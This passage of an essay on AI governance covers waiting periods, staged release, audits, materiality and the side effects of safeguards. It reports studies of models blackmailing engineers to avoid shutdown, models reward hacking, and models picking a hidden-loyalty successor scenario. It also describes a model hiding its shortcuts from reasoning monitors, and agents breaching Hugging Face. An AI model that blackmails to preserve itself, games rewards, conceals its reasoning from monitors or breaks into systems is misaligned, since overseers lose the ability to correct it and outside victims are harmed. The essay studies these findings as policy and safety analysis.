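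The waiting period is the most original part. If AI does much of the work of building its successor, a hidden fault in one model could affect the next before anyone finds it. Waiting two or three months would give testers time to look for such faults, though the wait would be less useful if models could detect when they were being tested.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term describes regulation that serves the industry it is supposed to control. Established companies can gain from strict rules because they can afford lawyers and testers that a new competitor cannot. They also understand the technology better than officials do, so officials may adopt the companies' view of which risks matter.

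That is a reasonable suspicion about any company that asks for regulation of its own industry, though a rule that Anthropic would profit from could still be necessary. The proposal also targets the most advanced developers, including Anthropic, and the waiting period would most disadvantage whichever company was ahead. The objection is stronger in the case of companies just behind the leaders, which would face the full burden as they caught up. It would also be stronger if the leading companies chose the evaluators or wrote the tests. Lawmakers could answer much of it by giving those jobs to people the companies neither select nor pay.

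### Releasing a model in stages

Staged release has a longer history in AI than thresholds. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time, but published only a small version. OpenAI feared that people would use the full model to produce fake news, spam and messages impersonating others. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. The intervals between releases gave researchers time to study how people used each version and whether software could recognise its writing.

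By November OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and its own detector recognised the full model's text about 95% of the time. Some critics concluded that the alarm had been silly, while others thought the company had gained useful practice for more capable models. The outcome cannot settle the dispute, because the warning itself may have prevented misuse. A staged release can also lose its effect if others reproduce the model. In August 2019 two young researchers published their own copy of the full model, three months before OpenAI released the original.

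A company can reverse a staged release only if it keeps the model on its own computers, which OpenAI did not do with GPT-2. Claude Mythos Preview was very good at finding security flaws, so in April 2026 Anthropic offered it first to organisations that maintain widely used software. Besides giving Anthropic time to see what happened, the delay gave these organisations a chance to repair flaws before attackers had a similar tool.

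In the EU's regulatory sandboxes, a company can develop and test a system under an authority's supervision for a limited time before selling it. The July 2026 amendments gave each country until August 2027 to have at least one sandbox in operation. Sandboxes reveal problems that appear within weeks among a small number of people, but are unlikely to reveal that a system slowly makes its users worse at their jobs.

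### Whether the rules change systems

Developers can easily satisfy a rule that requires a document without changing their systems. The best evidence that such rules work would be that developers changed or abandoned systems because of what they found. There is little evidence of this, and most studies measure whether organisations published the required documents.

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a law that lets employers use certain automated hiring tools only if the tool has had an independent audit for bias within the past year. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and notify applicants. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues looked for these audits and notices at 391 employers and found 18 audits and 13 notices.

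Employers that published no audit did not necessarily break the law. It covers only tools that replace human judgement or weigh heavily in the decision, and the employer decides whether its tool does. An outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer has no such tool or has ignored the law. Auditors also told researchers that some employers had paid for an audit and then, on legal advice, declined to publish it. Their lawyers seem to have feared that a poor result would help rejected applicants to sue.

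Public enforcement of the law added little. In December 2025, New York State's comptroller reported on the city's review of 32 companies. City officials had found one case of possible non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 among the same companies. Even full compliance would not have required employers to fix anything, because the law sets no result that a tool must achieve. A city that wanted better hiring tools would need to set a threshold and check that tools meet it.

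In Canada, researchers led by Joanna Redden published a register of about 300 automated tools in government in 2024, when the federal government had published fewer than 20 impact assessments. The gap makes compliance look worse than it is, because many of the tools do not make decisions about individuals or are older than the rule requiring assessments. The published assessments show what departments planned and how they scored themselves. Someone would have to compare the first assessment with the final one, and ask staff why the answers differ, to learn whether the process changed a system.

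Voluntary promises by the leading AI companies have a mixed record. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on their public disclosures about promises made in 2023 and 2024. The average score was about half the maximum, and the average for protecting models from theft was 17%. A company may do more than it discloses, particularly on security, so these scores measure openness better than safety.

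A company's own rule changed what it released in at least two cases, Anthropic's added safeguards in 2025 and OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra. The companies had reason to publicise such cases, or journalists uncovered them, so nobody can tell from them how often companies bent or ignored their rules.

Useful evidence does not yet exist for several of the rules. The EU's new bans are only days old, and no company has yet had to meet the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. No study seems to compare systems built with HUDERIA, the NIST framework or ISO/IEC 42005 with similar systems built without them. The EU could collect better evidence from December 2027, when authorities begin to receive assessments of fundamental rights on a standard form. If the form also had a field for what the deployer changed as a result, researchers could count how many assessments led to changes.

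## Whose concerns are counted, and the side effects of anticipation

Two difficulties would remain if all four premises of the argument for foresight were true. First, even a rule that changes the systems it covers protects people only from the harms its writers chose to list, and that choice favours some people over others. Second, predictions and safeguards change how people and AI models behave, sometimes for the worse.

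### Naming a risk is a choice

In September 2026 the heads of leading AI companies warned of runaway systems and even human extinction. In *Who Is AI Risk For?*, Domino and Weedon (2026) replied that such warnings had drawn attention away from what AI is already doing to people and their rights. They argue that companies and officials treat risk as an objective property of a model, when it results from "human choices about what to name, measure, and address". Harms that have been named get tests and staff before others do.

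If an association of landlords listed the risks of software that screens tenants, the list would probably include tenants who stop paying and lawsuits over discrimination. Tenants might list being refused a flat because of an eviction case that a court dismissed years ago. Both lists could be accurate, but software that avoided every risk on the landlords' list could still leave someone homeless.

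Domino and Weedon apply their argument to the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. News reports referred to a "rogue" agent and "out-of-control AI". Independent investigators treated governance as outside their scope, but described several human decisions that had contributed to the breach. OpenAI also acknowledged that one of its teams had noticed an agent from the experiment reaching the internet in May. If the danger lies partly in how people set up the test and what they did after May, improving the model is not enough, and someone should answer for those decisions.

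Domino and Weedon's argument shows that a list of risks needs a check on who wrote it and whom it leaves out. It does not show that the named risks are unreal. Doctors also choose what to measure, and high blood pressure kills people whether or not anyone measures it. The breach had an outside victim, so a danger that once sounded like science fiction had become one of the present harms that Domino and Weedon want people to discuss.

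The public would probably list different harms from the companies. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) describes a test of messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and those about existential risk had the least in every demographic group. The test measured persuasion, though, and a danger may fail to move people simply because they have never seen anything like it.

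### What a company has to report

Accounting rules require companies to report information that is "material", meaning important enough to matter to the reader. American rules use financial materiality, which counts only what matters to investors. Impact materiality covers harm that the company's activities could do to other people, even if that harm never costs the company anything. Under double materiality, companies must report both.

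Defenders of the financial standard argue that harm to others eventually costs the company money through fines, lawsuits or lost customers, so investors will hear about it anyway. Allmendinger and colleagues, who compared AI incidents with companies' filings, think this is true of only some harms. A person who suffers discrimination can complain or sue, but no particular person has a claim when a country's news becomes less reliable. This would explain why companies almost never mentioned harms to society as a whole in their filings, and why, for 245 of 383 disclosed incidents involving unsafe or faulty AI, they named only themselves as victims in the relevant passages.

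Fraud is a useful test of this explanation. People who lose money to a deepfake advertisement on Facebook are easy to identify, but American law largely shields platforms from liability for what other people post. Companies often left out fraud too. Whether they include a risk seems to depend on whether the victims can make them pay, not just on whether the victims can be identified.

Allmendinger and colleagues conclude that filings should also cover harm to others, or that public authorities should make such harm financially important by fining companies for it. Their evidence is indirect because they could see what companies disclosed but not what each risk cost the company, so some companies may have hidden expensive risks.

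Double materiality would not remove the problem of selection either. Europe's sustainability reporting standards already use it, but none of their ten topics specifically concerns AI. Companies that follow the standards are less likely to treat harms to local communities as material than harms to their own workers or customers. A fine gives a company a stronger reason to pay attention to a harm, but an authority must first decide that the harm deserves one.

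### When an "if" becomes a "then"

People can also choose badly by attending to harms that may never happen. In *If and Then* (2007), the German philosopher Alfred Nordmann made this objection to the ethics of nanotechnology, which was then attracting extravagant predictions. He described sentences that begin with a remote possibility and end with a demand for immediate attention. By the end, people have forgotten the "if", and "an imagined future overwhelms the present".

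Nordmann's most extreme example concerned immortality. Some people argued that if science could stop ageing, anyone who objected to the research would be letting others die. They had turned a speculation into a duty to support the research. Nordmann thought that ethical concern is scarce, so people who devote it to immortality have less left for current problems.

He did not object to every warning about the future. People who hear that the Netherlands will flood if global warming continues ask whether it will continue and whether they can stop it, which are questions about present conditions. A warning that AI might escape a test environment can work the same way if it makes someone inspect the environment, but not if it leads straight to a debate about how to live under machine rule.

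One of Nordmann's examples concerned AI. Some futurologists had proposed that criminal law should hold machines responsible if they became more autonomous. Nordmann doubted both the condition and the conclusion drawn from it. By 2026 the condition had partly come true, as AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems. His doubts about the conclusion have held up better, because the urgent questions were about people, such as who had configured the tests and who had noticed the first warning signs.

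This is also the best reply to his objection. Many readers would have seen the 2012 paper on how people might confine a powerful AI as speculation, yet it addressed a problem that several organisations faced 14 years later. However, the reply is based only on successes, and nobody seems to have counted how many speculative harms from 2012 have not occurred. A very bad outcome may deserve preparation even if it is unlikely, but only if there is some reason to think it is possible in practice and not just physically possible.

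In three survey experiments with 10,800 people, published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether distant fears use up people's concern for present harms. Reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Concern may therefore be less scarce than Nordmann supposed. The experiments did not measure effects on money or legislators' time, which are limited.

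Grunwald accepts that speculation has a place in thinking about new technology, provided that people make clear what knowledge it rests on and do not present it as applied ethics. People who warn about a behavior in AI models could say whether a model has shown it outside a test, only in a test, or never. Readers could then judge how hypothetical the warning is.

### Criticism that repeats the sales pitch

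The National Education Policy Center's *Start Where the Pain Is* summarises a 2024 essay by Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech. According to the summary, Vinsel argues that academics who publicly condemn the harms of technology often study the latest hyped invention, even though few people use it yet and it is not causing harm.

In 2021 Vinsel coined the term "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's boasts about its product and adds only that the product is frightening. Suppose a company claims that its AI can read voters' minds and change their votes. A critic who warns that this will end democracy repeats the company's claim and may make the product more attractive to the company's next client. The critic should first ask whether the software works. If it doesn't, the harm may be that campaigns waste their money and voters give up personal data for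 nothing.

Vinsel's complaint no longer fits chatbots well, because hundreds of millions of people use them. His advice to begin with people who are suffering is still useful. Someone who starts with tenants who cannot find a flat may discover that the cause is errors in an old database, which a search for the dangers of AI would have missed.

### What wider participation changes

People tend to draw on what they know when they list harms, as Rao and colleagues found with developers and researchers. Tantalaki and colleagues point out that experts may narrow the range of harms they consider, and that ordinary people may think of everyday consequences that experts overlook.

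Some studies support the idea that different groups anticipate different harms. In 2024 Jimin Mun and colleagues asked 295 people from varied backgrounds to suggest uses for AI and imagine what could go wrong. Their answers, which included a loss of trust in AI and in institutions, complemented the harms on experts' lists. In the same year, Kimon Kieslich and colleagues had 119 news readers, technology developers and content creators write short scenarios about how AI could damage the news, and the three groups expected different effects.

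So participation seems to change which harms appear on a list. Neither study checked whether the added harms later occurred, and a longer list is not always better. Someone must also decide whom to invite. *ECHO*, for example, relied mostly on students.

Consultation can leave people worse off if it has no effect on the decision. Suppose a housing office invites 30 tenants to three two-hour meetings about screening software it has already bought. The tenants spend a total of 180 hours in the meetings and ask that the software ignore dismissed eviction cases, but the contract does not allow changes. The office can now report that it consulted tenants, which makes the next complaint easier to reject, and fewer tenants will come next time.

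Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the American government on citizen participation, described this problem in 1969. She ranked forms of participation on a ladder of eight rungs. Consultation was fourth from the bottom, and she called it tokenism when people had no assurance that their views would influence the result. In 2020 Mona Sloane and colleagues warned of "participation-washing" in machine learning and argued that organisations should recognise participation as work. Paying the tenants would have been fair, but it would not have changed the software. The office needed to consult them before signing the contract and give them some power over its terms.

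### Predictions that change their own chances

In 1948 Robert Merton used the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" for a prediction that makes itself true, such as a rumour that a solvent bank will fail, which leads everyone to withdraw their money and so causes the failure. Nordmann found a milder case in Moore's Law, the forecast that the number of components on a computer chip would keep doubling at regular intervals. The forecast was roughly right for decades, partly because the industry used it as a plan.

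A self-defeating prediction makes itself false by prompting people to prevent what it describes. Suppose the chance of a wave of voice-cloning fraud next year is 60% if nobody expects it. Each percentage point in a public forecast persuades banks to take precautions that lower the chance by half a point. A forecaster who announces 60% cuts the real chance to 30% and may later look alarmist. An accurate forecast *f* must satisfy

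*f* = 60 − 0.5*f*,

so *f* is 40%. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954 that a correct public forecast can exist even when people react to it. But in this example the exaggerated forecast leaves customers safer than the correct one. People who issue warnings therefore have a reason to exaggerate, at least until the banks notice and stop believing them.

Anthropic's blackmail tests illustrate a self-defeating prediction about AI. In 2025 the company reported that models from several developers, including its own, sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. Anyone who predicted from this that later Claude models would do the same in those scenarios was soon wrong, because Anthropic changed how it trained them. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate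 near zero.

That success was partly misleading. Anthropic had trained Sonnet 4.5 on invented dilemmas that closely resembled the test. In situations far from that training, the model still misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on test-like scenarios can make misalignment harder to detect without greatly reducing it. They got better results by training on conversations in which the model advised users who faced ethical dilemmas of their own. About 3 million tokens (words or parts of words) of these conversations achieved the same result as about 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios, and the model also did better on a broader assessment.

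### Whether stories about bad AI make AI worse

Language models learn from huge amounts of text, including science fiction about murderous computers and research on how AI could deceive people. If models imitate the AI described in this text, the warnings could help to cause the harms they describe. Researchers tested this possibility in three sets of experiments.

*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (Hu, Wright and colleagues, January 2025) reports preliminary work at Anthropic. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing what people wanted, as the program that circled a lagoon to collect points did. The researchers had a model write two sets of fictional documents, one describing Claude as prone to reward hacking and the other describing it as never doing so. Neither set contained demonstrations of reward hacking. They then trained several models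 on one set or the other.

In the largest model, the rate of reward hacking rose from 4.7% to 9.1% after training on the first set and fell to 3.5% after training on the second. One of the other models showed no increase. When the researchers added more realistic training, like that used to turn a model into an assistant, the most harmful effects almost disappeared, though a few milder ones remained. The researchers also used far more text about reward hacking than training data would normally contain.

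Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, went further by training four versions of a small language model, with 6.9 billion parameters, from scratch. For two versions, they added invented documents to the ordinary web text. These documents made up about 1% of the total and showed AI systems either misbehaving or behaving well in difficult situations. For another version, they removed most discussion of AI.

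They then gave each model short scenarios with two possible actions. In one scenario, the model has to design its successor and can either follow its developers' goals or secretly make the successor loyal to the model's own goals. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any training as an assistant.

| Training text | Scenarios like those in the invented documents | Other scenarios |
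|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The results support the worry only weakly. The bad examples raised the rate by six points in scenarios that closely matched them, and not at all elsewhere. Choosing at random would give 50%, so even the model with the bad examples showed no clear preference for misbehaviour. Removing discussion of AI made a larger difference, which suggests that ordinary web text has some effect. Adding good examples had by far the largest effect.

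Once all four models had received the same training as assistants, the one with the bad examples made fewer misaligned choices than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. But when they added the bad examples only near the end of the initial training, some of the harm lasted. The models were far smaller than commercial ones, and choosing between two written answers is much simpler than acting in the world.

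Kutasov and colleagues studied the same question in Anthropic's models. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often in a test when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, which suggested that the model was falling back on what it had learned about AI in general. When they trained a model on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, along with stories about admirable AI, its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

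Anthropic said it believed the "original source" of the blackmail was internet text that portrays AI as evil (Euronews, 2026). The experiments do not quite prove that, because a remedy can work without showing what caused the problem. Kutasov and colleagues also blame a gap in Anthropic's training, which had consisted almost entirely of conversations and had not covered situations where a model can use tools to act. The model may have picked up the behaviour from internet text, but Anthropic had not yet trained it to act differently.

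*Consider keeping your threat models private*, a short post on a forum for effective altruists, draws a stronger conclusion from Hu's experiment, arguing that publishing descriptions of how AI might cause harm may make AI more likely to cause it. The later results favour a less drastic remedy than secrecy, since developers can add good examples to the training text, or leave some warnings out of it while people continue to read them. Tice and colleagues think that filtering may still be worthwhile for some material, such as detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, which could help a model work out when it is being monitored.

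### A penalty that hid the shortcuts

Safeguards can also change behaviour in ways their designers did not want. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of trouble. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to this written reasoning.

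Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The model could avoid the penalty either by giving up a shortcut or by leaving it out of its reasoning, which kept any advantage the shortcut gave. Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have seen a large improvement and missed the rise in concealed shortcuts.

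The effect was foreseeable, because in March 2025 OpenAI researchers had published an experiment in which a model punished for writing about cheating learned to cheat without writing about it. Google cites its own result as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning. As with the flattering version of GPT-4o, people understood the general danger but did not prevent a particular instance of it. One accidental run cannot show how large the effect would be in other models.

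### Warnings that reach the wrong people

A published warning can also teach people how to cause harm. In 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, then a leader of an Egyptian militant group and later of al-Qaeda, wrote in a memo that he and his associates had become aware of biological weapons only because their enemies kept saying how easy such weapons were to make. The people who issued those warnings wanted governments to prepare.

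AI researchers faced a similar choice in 2022. Fabio Urbina and colleagues at a small American company normally used AI to find drugs that were not poisonous. For a conference on chemical weapons, they had it look for poisonous molecules instead. In under six hours, their system proposed 40,000 molecules that it scored as suitable, including the nerve agent VX. They published an account to alert other scientists but withheld some details that would have helped someone repeat the work.

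How much to publish depends on what defenders need and what attackers already know. A bank that warns customers about cloned voices gives fraudsters little new information and may protect someone's savings, but publishing an unrepaired flaw in the bank's own checks would mainly help thieves. Computer security researchers usually report software flaws privately to the maker and publish them after a fixed period, often 90 days. Companies could treat their impact assessments similarly, publishing the kinds of harm they expect and giving the dangerous details only to a regulator.

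But secrecy makes it harder to check which concerns an assessment includes. If the housing office kept its whole assessment confidential to stop tenants from gaming the software, they would never learn that it had left out dismissed eviction cases. Assessors should therefore withhold instructions for misuse but disclose who may be harmed.

### Rules that move a harm

Preventing a harm in one place may cause it to reappear in another. Paz argues that regulation tends to move harm from regulated companies to unregulated ones, or to places where fewer people are watching. A company might also split a system into parts so that none counts as high-risk. He does not measure any such cases, but examples exist.

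In 2018, to combat sex trafficking, the United States made websites liable for promoting prostitution, and the authorities seized the best-known site. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2021 that the market had scattered across many platforms. Some had moved abroad, which made it harder for American investigators to gather evidence.

Safeguards inside a company can have a similar effect. OpenAI needed people to label examples of abusive text so it could build a filter to keep ChatGPT from producing it. *Time* reported in 2023 that a contractor's workers in Kenya did this for less than $2 an hour, reading graphic descriptions of violence and child abuse. Some said the work had left them mentally scarred. The filter protected millions of users, but a list of harms to users would not have included the harm to these workers.

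Paz probably overstates how often harm moves elsewhere instead of decreasing. In 2009, Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of local measures against crime, such as better street lighting. Crime moved elsewhere in about a quarter of the observations. About as often, it fell outside the area that the measure covered. These findings may not apply to AI, but they are a reason to measure displacement before assuming that it cancels the benefit.

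### Testing the principles too

Principles and rules can fail for the same reasons as AI systems, so they need the same scrutiny. Their writers may represent some people badly, and those who must follow the rules may learn to satisfy the wording while the harm continues. Before adopting a principle, its writers can ask people outside their own group which harms are missing, and test how a company trying to avoid it would respond. They should also decide beforehand what evidence would show that the principle had failed.

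The EU could do this with its new ban on AI systems that make intimate images without consent. Counting the illegal apps that disappear from online shops would be easy, but it would repeat the mistake of counting only the shortcuts mentioned in a model's output. Regulators could also ask victims' organisations and schools how many cases they see each year. If the apps disappear but the number of cases stays the same, people have probably found other tools, and the rule needs to change.
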